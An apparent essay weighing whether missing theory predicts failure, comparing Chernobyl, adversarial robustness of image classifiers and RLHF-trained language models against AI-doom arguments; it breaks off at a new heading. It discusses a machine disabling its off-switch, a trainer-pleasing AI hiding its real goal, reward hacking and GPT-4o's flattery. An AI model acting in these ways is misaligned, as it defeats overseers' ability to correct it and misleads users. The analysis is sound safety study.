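By 1986 engineers understood reactors far better, and xenon was no longer a surprise. The reactor that exploded that year at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was an RBMK, a type that used graphite to slow the neutrons and water to carry away the heat. In this design, the water's main effect on the neutrons is to absorb them. When the water boils, the steam absorbs fewer, so *k* rises, the reactor gets hotter and more water boils. The effect was strongest at low power. The American Nuclear Society's *Chernobyl Through the Mist of Decades* treats the design as so central to the accident that explaining the accident requires describing the plant in detail.

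The shutdown system also had a flaw. The control rods had graphite sections below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod was inserted from its highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and raised *k* there for a few seconds. Soviet specialists had evidence of the danger. During an accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975, power continued to rise for several seconds after the operators pressed the shutdown button, and the authorities kept the accident secret. In 1983, engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania measured the effect of the rods directly. The designers told the other plants about the flaw but had not corrected it by 1986.

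On the night of 26 April, the operators at Chernobyl were preparing a test of the plant's electrical supply. The reactor's power had fallen too low, and xenon that had built up in the core was keeping it down. To compensate, they pulled out most of the control rods. *The Xenon Trap* (2026) reports that they left fewer than the required minimum of 15 in the core. The reactor was producing about 200 megawatts of heat, although the test plan called for at least 700. The operators began the test at 1:23 a.m. and pressed the shutdown button less than a minute later. Within seconds the power rose to roughly ten times the reactor's rated maximum, and the core blew apart.

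Two workers died that night, and 28 people died of radiation sickness in the following months. Estimates of later cancer deaths start in the thousands. In a passage quoted by the Institution of Chemical Engineers, Valery Legasov, a Soviet investigator, blamed neglect by scientific managers and designers and wrote that there was no single culprit.

Some people already had the knowledge that would have prevented the explosion, but it did not reach the control room. The operators broke a rule about the rods, and nobody had made clear to them that doing so could cause the emergency shutdown to trigger an explosion. Engineers later changed the shutdown systems of all RBMKs to respond faster. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), seven of these reactors remain in use, all in Russia and all with safety improvements based on the accident.

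Power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five large ones have melted or exploded: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima in Japan. That is about one for every 4,000 years of operation, compared with about one for every 500 among American boilers in the 1880s. These rates understate the relative danger of reactors, because a reactor accident can do far more damage than a boiler explosion, but people who worked from a theory did have accidents less often.

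### From reactors to superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss nuclear reactors, space probes and computer security in a chapter called "A Cursed Problem". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises their argument that a self-amplifying reaction can escalate faster than people can respond, and that the margin for error may be narrow. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of a superintelligence, which might escape control after a fairly small change.

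Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Chicago Pile-1 had almost none of the visible signs of safety. It had no containment building, it stood in the middle of a city, and young men waiting for their military draft stacked the bricks. In their account, it was safe because Fermi understood it. Inspectors and rulebooks would have helped little if nobody had known what was happening inside the bricks. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people are very far from understanding AI even a fraction as well. They concede that Fermi could have been wrong, and that an unknown effect might have left part of Chicago uninhabitable. They consider the gamble defensible, partly because it could not have destroyed humanity.

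Their comparison is right about the first pile. While *k* is below 1, a pile with a few stray neutrons settles at a steady level, about ten times the stray supply if *k* is 0.9 and a hundred times if it is 0.99. Someone stacking the same bricks without a theory would have seen each larger pile level off at a higher reading, until one kept rising. A careful experimenter might have noticed the pattern and plotted a curve like Fermi's, but would not have known what would happen past the end of the curve, or that a half-percent margin separated a slow rise from a very fast one.

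However, a builder with no theory would probably not have got that far. The first of the exponential piles reached only 0.87, and getting above 1 required pure materials in the right arrangement. A pile built without that knowledge usually could not sustain a chain reaction. Much of what physicists needed to know to start a chain reaction was also what they needed to know to control it, so ignorance that would have made a working pile dangerous also tended to prevent anyone from building one. AI developers have no such protection. They can train a system without understanding it, so they could reach a dangerous level of ability while still knowing little about control. On this point, the pessimists' case is stronger than the reactor comparison suggests.

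Chernobyl complicates their remark about inspectors and rulebooks. Once some people understand a technology, others have to operate it, and safety then depends on procedures that pass on that knowledge. The first pile could do without such procedures because Fermi, who understood it, was present.

The 0.65% margin is a property of uranium-235 that physicists measured. The most serious objection is that nobody has measured anything like it for AI. Kraus writes that Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear why they expect a clean break between AI systems weak enough to study safely and the first ones powerful enough to be a point of no return. He suggests they may be assuming that machine intelligence will jump sharply past some threshold, as human intelligence did compared with chimpanzee intelligence. Without such a jump, Christiano's point about learning from weaker systems would stand.

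Other reviewers have also criticised the book's comparisons. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that it relies on parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. Transformer's *Book Review*, though partly favourable, calls the book's five pages on reactors and Chernobyl "particularly misplaced".

Yudkowsky and Soares answer part of this in an imagined dialogue about the bricks. One character says there is no reason to worry because scientists cannot agree on where the threshold is, and the other replies that this is a reason to stop until they know. That is a good reply to someone who accepts that a threshold exists. In the dialogue, the way the bricks warm each other already suggests a self-reinforcing process. The closest equivalent in AI would be systems that help to build better systems, where something like *k* would measure how much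 further improvement each improvement produces. Researchers have tried to estimate this figure but disagree about it, and even a firm value would show how fast AI improves, not how much more capable an AI has to be before people can no longer correct it.

The comparison shows that a technology can have a narrow margin, and that people who don't know about it could cross it without warning. It gives no reason to think that AI has one, so anyone using it to predict failure would need a separate reason. Anyone confident that the margin is wide is also guessing. Fermi was in a better position than either, because he had built about thirty piles that could not hurt anyone and measured how close each came to a self-sustaining chain reaction.

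## Image classifiers: accuracy without theory, robustness still missing

Fermi's group could calculate how a reactor would behave before they finished building it. People who train neural networks cannot do this, and for years many researchers took that as a reason to avoid them. Image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows, are a good test of whether a missing theory predicts failure, because researchers had two goals for them and no theory of how to reach either. They wanted classifiers to be accurate on new pictures, and to be robust, meaning still right after someone has slightly altered the picture. Classifiers are now very accurate on standard tests, but researchers have only partial remedies for the lack of robustness, which they noticed thirteen years ago.

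### Why theorists distrusted neural networks

A neural network receives a picture as a list of numbers, the colour values of its pixels, and passes them through layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. The last layer produces a score for each possible label. The initial weights are random, so the first scores are useless.

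Developers train the network by gradient descent on pictures that people have labelled. For each batch of pictures, a program calculates the loss, a number that is high when the network favours wrong labels. It then calculates how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many thousands of times.

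Theorists had two objections. The first was that gradient descent only moves downhill. If the loss is convex (shaped like a bowl), every downhill path leads to the lowest point, so training provably succeeds. The loss of a neural network is more like a mountain range, and nobody could guarantee that training would not stop in a high valley. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, who pioneered neural networks for images, writes that this attitude led the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with proofs, despite ample evidence that the networks worked.

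The other objection was that a network with more weights than training pictures might memorise the pictures and learn nothing that applies to new ones, a failure statisticians call overfitting. Similarly, a formula with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through ten points on a graph and still swing wildly between them. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) explains that classical theory recommended a model of intermediate complexity, because one that is too simple fits even its training data badly and one that is too complex overfits.

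### The ImageNet result

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 researchers competed each year to sort some of them into 1,000 categories. The main score was the top-5 error, the share of pictures whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network that got a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

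*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a network with 60 million weights trained on 1.3 million pictures, or about 46 weights per picture. On the test pictures from the 2010 ImageNet contest, its top guess was wrong 39.7% of the time, and the correct label was missing from its top five guesses 18.9% of the time.

Theory had never shown that such a network would fail. It gave an upper limit on a model's error rate on new pictures, but for a network this large the limit was too high to rule anything out. Many researchers had taken the lack of a guarantee as a prediction of failure. After 2012 most of them switched to neural networks, and accuracy kept rising. The highest single-guess accuracy on ImageNet that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found was 91.0%, which a model reached in 2022.

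### Memorising random labels

Researchers built accurate image classifiers without being able to explain why they worked. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained ordinary networks on pictures with random labels, so a photograph of a frog might be labeled "truck". The networks could fit this data only by memorizing the labels. Zhang and colleagues expected training to slow down badly or fail.

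Their main tests used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. One of their networks had about 1.65 million weights, or 33 per training picture. Its results without any of the usual aids against overfitting were as follows:

| Labels during training | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 86% |
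| Random | 100% | 10% |

Guessing would achieve 10% accuracy. The network had memorised all the random labels, which took only slightly longer than learning the correct ones. On ImageNet, a network learned 95% of a million random labels with no change to the training settings. Networks could even memorise labels for pictures made of noise.

This ruled out the standard explanations of why networks do well on new pictures, which assumed that something kept the networks from memorising. One explanation used Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a type of model can match labels chosen by coin flips. With *n* training examples *x*ᵢ, it is the average, over random choices of σᵢ = +1 or −1, of the largest value of (1/*n*) Σ σᵢ*h*(*x*ᵢ) over all models *h* of that type. If it is near 0, the models cannot memorise, and theory guarantees that they will do about as well on new examples as on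 the training examples. Zhang and colleagues' networks could match nearly any labels, so their Rademacher complexity was near 1 and the theory gave no useful guarantee.

Another explanation was that standard training techniques, such as a penalty on large weights, kept the networks simple. Those techniques raised accuracy on new pictures only from 86% to 89%, so most of the network's success did not depend on them. The same network, trained the same way, could learn patterns that applied to new pictures when the labels were correct but not when they were random, and theory at the time did not explain the difference.

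### How far theory has caught up

Zhang and colleagues' result prompted a lot of research, but *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) still found no satisfactory explanation. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (August 2026) still treats it as a puzzle that fitting the training data perfectly does so little harm. Researchers have also found that as a model grows, its error on new data first rises, as classical theory predicts, but starts to fall again once the model is large enough to fit the training data perfectly.

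Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, but they still write that understanding "remains primitive" and that developers discover training methods largely by trial and error. They point to some useful theory. Simple formulas describe how a network's performance improves with its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Other results let developers find good settings on a small network and carry them over to a large one.

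They also respond to the objection that, after decades of trying, researchers would already have found a theory if one existed. They say that successful networks are recent, so theorists have only lately had the right systems to study, that the field is much larger than it was, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. An optimist can discount the failed search for an alignment method on the same grounds. In this case, however, the lack of a theory did not stop anyone from building accurate classifiers.

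### Alchemy, and LeCun's list

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted a prize for a paper he and Ben Recht had written ten years earlier, and used his speech to complain that machine learning had become alchemy. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* reports that he credited alchemists with advances in metallurgy, glass-making and medicine. But he worried that people were using poorly understood systems in healthcare and public debate, where he wanted systems to rest on verifiable knowledge.

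LeCun replied the next day that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He wrote that artifacts have "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", because theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only when it has become useful. He compared sticking to methods with proofs to looking for lost car keys under a street light because the light is better there.

Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than it seemed. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods speed up the work. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems so that newcomers could learn what experts knew by intuition. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht explained that they mainly used "rigour" to mean better experiments. They also praised batch normalisation, a popular training technique, for working amazingly well although nobody understands it. LeCun accepted the point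 about teaching but doubted that simple theorems about neural networks exist.

The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* agrees with LeCun about practical goals but defends theorists who study the simplest cases first to understand the terrain. The argument continued for years, and in a 2024 conference talk, *Is this really science?*, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University offered what he called a lukewarm defence of alchemy.

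LeCun supported his claim with five historical examples, and they fit it unevenly.

| LeCun's example | First in use | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Lens and telescope | Spectacles in the 1280s, telescope in 1608 | Kepler explained the telescope in 1611 |
| Steam engine | 1698 | 1824 |
| Aeroplane | 1903 | Theory of how wings produce lift, about 1902 to 1918 |
| Radio and data communication | 1890s | Information theory in 1948, but theory of radio waves in 1865 |
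| Computer | 1940s | Turing's theory of computing machines in 1936 |

The steam engine fits best. The aeroplane, which Simon and colleagues also cite, fits fairly well, although the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel in 1901 to measure lift themselves after published figures misled them. Radio fits only if we leave out James Clerk Maxwell, whose equations implied the existence of radio waves some thirty years before anyone used them to send a message. Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer on paper before anyone had built an electronic one. Nuclear reactors, which are not on LeCun's list, also came after the theory. "Often" would therefore be more accurate than "almost always".

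The list also has a selection problem, because it contains only things that worked. It leaves out perpetual motion machines, for example, which inventors kept trying to build until thermodynamics explained why they would all fail. The examples show that people can succeed without a theory, but not how often they do.

LeCun's best evidence is the history of neural networks, which researchers turned away from even though they worked. But these sceptics had a known solution and distrusted it despite the test results. LeCun's own networks were reading handwritten digits by about 1990. Pessimists about superintelligence say that nobody has comparable test results for alignment, and the history of neural networks does not refute that claim.

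### Whether safety can work the same way

In 2019 LeCun defended a similar attitude towards AI safety. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had argued in Scientific American that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and others objected on Facebook. The forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion.

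Russell's example was a machine rewarded only for fetching coffee. Someone might switch it off first, but the machine has a button that would disable that person. Pressing the button is the best strategy for getting the reward, even though nobody gave the machine a wish for power or survival.

LeCun replied that nobody would be foolish enough to give a very powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. If the safeguards proved inadequate, developers could change the machine's objective, which he thought much easier than changing a person's. He said mistakes would happen, as they had with early jetliners that lost their wings, and people would correct them. He cited his employer, Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks, and later time spent in the app, once it saw the side effects.

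Russell said this proved his point, because Facebook's reach of billions of people made it powerful and it had still started out with the wrong objective. He doubted that people could work out the right objective in advance and put it into the machine. He proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore avoid interfering with things whose value they do not know.

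By the end the two sides agreed on much. LeCun accepted that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed objective and that people must therefore be able to change it. He thought the remaining disagreement was about the risk, which he considered small, of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. He also thought the discussion premature, since nobody yet had a good design for an autonomous machine that devises new strategies in the real world. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, answered that as systems become more powerful, exploiting a badly specified objective becomes easier and the damage becomes greater. That could leave people little warning or time to react.

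So LeCun's method requires that people notice a failure and can still change the system, as boilermakers could after an explosion. His record is a good reason to trust him on how to make AI systems more capable, but a weaker reason to trust his forecast about safety, because he was right about a problem on which every experiment gave a clear score. The second problem with image classifiers shows what can happen when the score is unreliable.

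### Slightly altered pictures

In 2013 two groups of researchers reported that a slight change to a picture, sometimes too small for a person to notice, could make a classifier mislabel it. A high score on ordinary test pictures doesn't show whether a classifier has this weakness, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as common for a model to score well on them without having learned anything robust.

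Many of the defences that researchers proposed did not work. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine that a leading conference had just accepted. The designers had claimed, without formal proof, that these defences would hold even against an opponent who knew everything about the network. Seven of the nine relied on an effect that made them look stronger than they were. The three researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues found that many newer defences also failed, although their designers had tried to test them more carefully.

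RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended classifiers in a standard way. On its main CIFAR-10 list, an attack may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A classifier gets credit for an image only if it labels the original correctly and the test finds no permitted change that makes it mislabel the image. The table gives the best entry from selected years, as listed in April 2026.

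| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Best from 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best from 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Best from 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| Best from 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The undefended classifier is right about 95% of the time, yet the test could fool it on every picture. The best defended classifier still fails on about one picture in four. Its developers had added 300 million artificial pictures to a training set of 50,000. That classifier still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), so its record had stood for about two years. Bunzel gives 99.5% as the best accuracy of any classifier on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, a level researchers reached by about 2020.

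Defences also reduce accuracy. Bunzel compared 96 defended classifiers from this list with undefended ones of the same or a similar design, and found that the defended ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures. A company that expects no attacks therefore has a reason not to defend its classifiers. This resembles Christiano's worry that AI companies can sell good products without solving alignment.

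A perfect score on this test may be impossible, because a permitted change sometimes alters what the picture shows. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, who built the leading classifier, estimated that people would get only about 90% right. Their classifier still falls well short of that, even though the pictures are tiny and there are only ten possible labels.

### Average case and worst case

Accuracy and robustness have different measures of success. Let *W*(*x*) be 1 if the classifier mislabels picture *x* and 0 if it gets it right. The ordinary error is the average of *W*(*x*) over all pictures. The robust error is the average, over all pictures, of the maximum of *W*(*x* + δ) over every permitted change δ. A classifier can therefore have an ordinary error near zero and a robust error of 100%.

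A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 colour values. If each can move by up to 8 steps in either direction, it has 17 possible settings, so there are 17^3072 versions of the picture, a number with more than 3,700 digits. Suppose that one version in a billion fools the classifier. An opponent needs to find only one of these and can search cleverly, but someone who tried a million versions at random would have about a one in a thousand chance of finding one, and an ordinary user would almost certainly never see one.

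Accuracy is easier to measure reliably than robustness. With 10,000 test pictures, researchers can measure ordinary accuracy to within about half a percentage point, as long as the pictures resemble those the classifier will be used on. They can therefore tell almost at once if a new idea is bad. Nobody can check every altered version of a picture, so a robustness test counts only the failures it finds, and a better search may find more. The second-ranked classifier on RobustBench scored 75.3% on the usual test and 73.1% on a stronger one. Four of the 98 defended classifiers on the list score below 1.4%, although two of those four come from papers at leading conferences.

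Researchers were therefore using trial and error on both accuracy and robustness, but with robustness they often could not see the errors. Some defences that looked like progress before 2018 only seemed to work because researchers had not found their weak points. Once the field had a stronger common test, defences improved fairly steadily for several years, which suggests that poor measurement had been part of the difficulty. Progress on the leaderboard has since stalled, so measurement was not the only problem.

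A proof would remove the uncertainty, because it covers every permitted change at once. One 2020 entry on the list has such a proof. It guarantees the right label for 32% of pictures, and the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures was only 45%.

In 2012 nobody could explain why a large network should do well on new pictures, and in 2013 nobody knew how to make classifiers robust. Anyone who predicted failure for these reasons was wrong about accuracy but right about robustness, since classifiers remained fragile for a long time despite hundreds of attempts to fix them. Theory was lacking in both cases, so its absence cannot explain the different outcomes.

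### Which problem alignment resembles

In the 2019 debate, LeCun treated alignment as more like accuracy than robustness. In his view, developers watch how a system behaves, notice what is wrong and change its objective. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the discussion, was also more optimistic than Russell. She expected that combining machine learning with symbolic reasoning would improve alignment and ability together.

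The optimists have a good argument that nobody in the debate stated in these terms. Altered pictures are a problem for image classifiers because an opponent is looking for failures. An AI system that wants what its developers want has no reason to look for gaps in its instructions. Treating the system as an opponent assumes that alignment has already failed, which is what the pessimists are supposed to show.

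Russell and Bengio treat alignment as more like robustness. Bengio's reason does not depend on a hostile machine. LeCun had suggested that powerful AI systems could set the objectives of other AI systems, much as one network in a generative adversarial network judges the pictures that another produces. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that training a system against a fixed judge does not work because the system ends up producing one kind of output that the judge happens to like.

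His reply partly answers the argument about opponents. Training is a search for whatever gets a high score. If the judge makes a mistake, training may find and reinforce it, even when neither the developers nor the system intended harm. The CoinRun AI, which ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin, is a mild example. Training that searches harder should find more of a judge's mistakes, which supports Bengio's claim that the problem grows with ability.

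The harm a single failure can do also matters. People accept a photo program that is wrong one time in a hundred. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving alignment while Russell would not be, because the remaining 0.1% could be a catastrophe for everyone. When one failure could do that much harm, good average performance is not enough, even if nobody is looking for failures.

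How closely alignment resembles robustness therefore depends on the system. For a program that labels photographs or answers routine questions, most failures are easy to see and do little harm, so LeCun's approach is reasonable. A superintelligence acting on its own in situations developers cannot check must meet a standard much closer to worst-case reliability. The comparison is still imperfect, because developers can restrict what a system is allowed to do and may be able to examine its internal workings, whereas a classifier on RobustBench must withstand any permitted change without such safeguards.

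A theory of neural networks might not close this gap. Simon and colleagues hope such a theory will eventually provide rigorous foundations for AI safety, but they say the emerging work favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over worst-case guarantees.

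## Language models that learned to follow instructions

Getting a language model to do what people ask is part of the alignment problem itself, whereas image classification only resembles it. In 2015 nobody knew how to tell a general-purpose machine what people want. By the end of 2022 anyone could ask ChatGPT for something in ordinary English and usually get roughly what they meant. Developers achieved this without a theory of human values or of neural networks, and they still cannot reliably predict how a new round of training will change a model.

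### The worry about wishes

Early writers on AI safety often imagined a powerful AI as a machine that maximises a utility function, a formula that gives every possible outcome a score. The designers would write the formula, and the machine would look for the action that led to the highest score. If the designers left out something they cared about, nothing in the formula would lead the machine to protect it.

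Yudkowsky told a story along these lines in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). An imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, increases the probability of any outcome its owner can specify. The owner is in a wheelchair and his mother is trapped in a burning building. The device cannot take instructions in English, so he shows it a photograph of her and asks for the greatest possible distance between her and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each correction leaves another gap, because he also cares about her health, her state of mind and even the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish smaller than "an entire human morality" is safe.

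*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) collects later statements of the same worry. (This Barnett co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* and is not the Barnett who wrote with Gillen.) In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI said that the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room was a pretty realistic picture of AI. The same year, MIRI wrote in its research agenda that writing out people's full intentions in machine-readable form was "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks.

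The agenda also suggested that a machine might get around the problem by learning what people want, much as a system can learn to pick out cats in photographs. Nobody can write a rule for recognizing cats, but people can train a system to do it from examples.

### Comparisons in place of a formula

Reward learning from human feedback follows roughly that suggestion. People often cannot describe what they want precisely enough for a machine, but they can usually tell which of two attempts is better. Developers train one network to predict these choices, then use its predictions to train another. For a language model, the usual steps are:

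1. Developers train a network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. The network can then continue almost any text, but it does not reliably treat a question as a request. It may follow one exam question with another.
2. People write good answers to a sample of requests, and developers train the network further on these.
3. The network produces several answers to the same request, and people rank them.
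4. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that fits the rankings. It predicts that a person will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the choices people actually made become more probable.
5. The first network writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. What the training maximises is *r*(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)), where π₀(*y*) is the probability that the network would have given answer *y* before this step, π(*y*) is the probability now, and β is a number the developers choose.

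The second term in that expression penalizes the network for drifting from where it started. If the network becomes ten times as likely to give some answer as it was at the start, the answer loses 2.3β points. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those that people compared. Without it, the network tends to drift towards strange text to which the reward model wrongly gives high scores. Bengio raised the same weakness in his argument with LeCun.

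In an early demonstration published in 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define as a formula. A person watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip and land upright repeatedly. Each choice carries at most one bit of information, so the person supplied at most about 900 bits, enough to store about 110 letters of text. The robot learned how to move by practising in the simulation, and needed the person's choices only to learn which movements to aim for.

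In 2022 OpenAI reported how it had used the method to make a product. It hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and used their work to train versions of its language model GPT-3, which it called InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, people preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time. The additional training for the large model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

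The contractors agreed with one another only about three-quarters of the time, so the model had no single standard to learn. To check that it had not merely learned its trainers' tastes, OpenAI also had contractors who had taken no part in the training judge its outputs, and their preferences were similar. The models remained flawed. For example, InstructGPT wrote worse abuse than GPT-3 when explicitly asked for abusive text.

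OpenAI had a strong commercial incentive to solve this part of alignment, because customers don't want an assistant that answers a question with another question, and they would have noticed if OpenAI had failed. The parts of alignment that worry Christiano lack this commercial pressure.

### Barnett's argument and the replies

Barnett published his post in October 2023, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4. He separates three things that an AI might have:

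- It might understand what people value, in the sense that the knowledge is somewhere inside it.
- It might give people a usable judge of outcomes, which they could ask whether a given outcome is good and expect a sensible answer.
- It might care about those values and act on them.

He claims that GPT-4 had largely achieved the second of these, at about the level of an ordinary person. It answered moral questions reasonably and did what people meant, not just what they literally said. He infers that one obstacle on MIRI's list, value identification, was easier to overcome than MIRI had suggested. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

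Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misunderstood the argument. He wrote that at no point since 1996 had he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He argued that values are complicated, so it is hard to make an AI prefer what we value, and being able to predict our values does not give it those preferences.

In the discussion under Barnett's post, one of MIRI's defenders said a program that asks GPT-4 what is good has no clear advantage over one that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers, and that nobody thinks the telephone solves alignment. An opponent called this a bad comparison because a stranger on the telephone is slower than the AI and doesn't know the context, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and follow every step of its reasoning. I think the opponent is right about the comparison, but his answer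 assumes that the part of the system that judges what is good will also decide what the system does.

A defender of MIRI and a critic debated what training can correct. The defender argued that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, since bad reasoning about chemistry will probably also spoil its reasoning about economics. He said wrong preferences don't have this effect, because an AI that cares less about people can be just as good at astrophysics. The critic replied that developers decide what training penalizes, so if half of the training examples are about behaving well, bad behaviour is penalized as much as bad chemistry. The defender answered with an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi and believes that pleasing its trainers is the best way to get the chance. It would behave just like an AI with the intended goal, so training on behaviour could not tell them apart.

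The critic is right about every mistake that shows in behaviour, but as the defender says, some might not show. Neither could say how often training produces mistakes that stay hidden. Another commenter asked the pessimists how they knew that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without having them, and what observation would distinguish the two. That is a fair question, and people who are sure that GPT-4 does have human preferences should answer it too.

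Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, turned the dispute to a better question. He accepted that current language models care about people's preferences, but thought the hard part was getting a powerful AI to care about them robustly. By this he meant that the AI has no competing aims, does not come to seek approval for its own sake, and still behaves well when it works much harder towards its goals. He said he would change his mind if there were a language model that nobody could trick into breaking its rules, even without extra filters. Image classifiers have failed to meet a similar standard since 2013.

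### What each side had written beforehand

Yudkowsky is right on the narrowest point, that *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* does not claim an AI would fail to understand people. The story's Outcome Pump has no mind. MIRI's 2017 agenda draws the distinction he relies on, that a system clever enough to work out the intended goal must still "somehow be deliberately constructed to pursue" it. Yudkowsky wrote in a note added to the story in May 2024 that its example is not literally about an AI. One reviewer of Barnett's post found this implausible, and many readers have taken the story as a parable about AI since it appeared. But the story does plainly claim that human values are complicated, which is the claim he defends in the note.

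Barnett is right that MIRI treated the specification of goals as a serious problem in its own right. Soares said in 2017 that the critical work lay mostly in two problems, designing a good process for learning values and connecting the AI correctly to the result. In 2016 he had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Language models learned to extract them well enough for everyday requests as a side effect of predicting text, plus some training on comparisons. Soares later answered that everyday judgement, such as knowing that a woman in labour with a flat tyre should call an ambulance, was never the hard part. He said the difficulty is finding goals that stay good when a superintelligence pursues them as hard as it can.

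That answer is consistent with what MIRI had written, but MIRI had often used everyday examples, such as a broom that floods a room while filling a cauldron. GPT-4 would rarely make that kind of mistake. Rob Bensinger of MIRI also conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to be so good with language before it could match people at science in general. They had expected little time in which a weaker AI that understood ordinary speech could help with alignment.

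The optimists have less of a record of prediction. Barnett was explaining a success he had already seen, although he did offer to bet that AI systems would soon judge outcomes about as reliably as people. The 2017 researchers have a better claim to foresight, since they published their method before there were useful chatbots. A year after his post, Barnett wrote that he had used careless language and that readers had predictably misunderstood him. He restated his point more simply, saying that people around 2015 worried that AI would follow instructions literally to disastrous extremes, and that language models usually don't.

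In 2015 nobody could write down what people want, and nobody can now. The predicted failure did not happen, because developers found that they could get a useful assistant without writing it down. This is a clear counterexample to the inference from "no known solution" to "probable failure". A person who had counted the failed attempts to define human values would have learned something about definitions but little about the method that worked.

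However, it is a counterexample for a system that answers questions, and the pessimists were mainly making forecasts about more powerful systems. Some of the evidence for what might go wrong with those systems comes from failures of the same method.

### A flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model most ChatGPT users talked to. Users soon noticed that it praised nearly everything, and they posted examples of it admiring absurd business plans and congratulating someone who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

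OpenAI attributed the flattery to a change in the reward. It had added a signal based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. People tend to like agreement, and the new signal weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The model had done well in OpenAI's usual tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that something about the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway.

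In a sense, this was the old worry about wishes being granted too literally. The thumbs ratings were a flawed measure of what people want, and training optimized for them too closely. But this time people saw the result within hours and could reverse it within days.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* treats this cycle as the way AI becomes safe. It argues that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed problems and patched them, without ever discovering a key "solution to AI alignment". The GPT-4o episode fits that description well, but it also shows how much the cycle relies on somebody noticing the problem. Flattery is hard to notice from inside a single conversation because each user likes the answer they get, as OpenAI's own trial users did.

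### Insecure code and the villain inside the model

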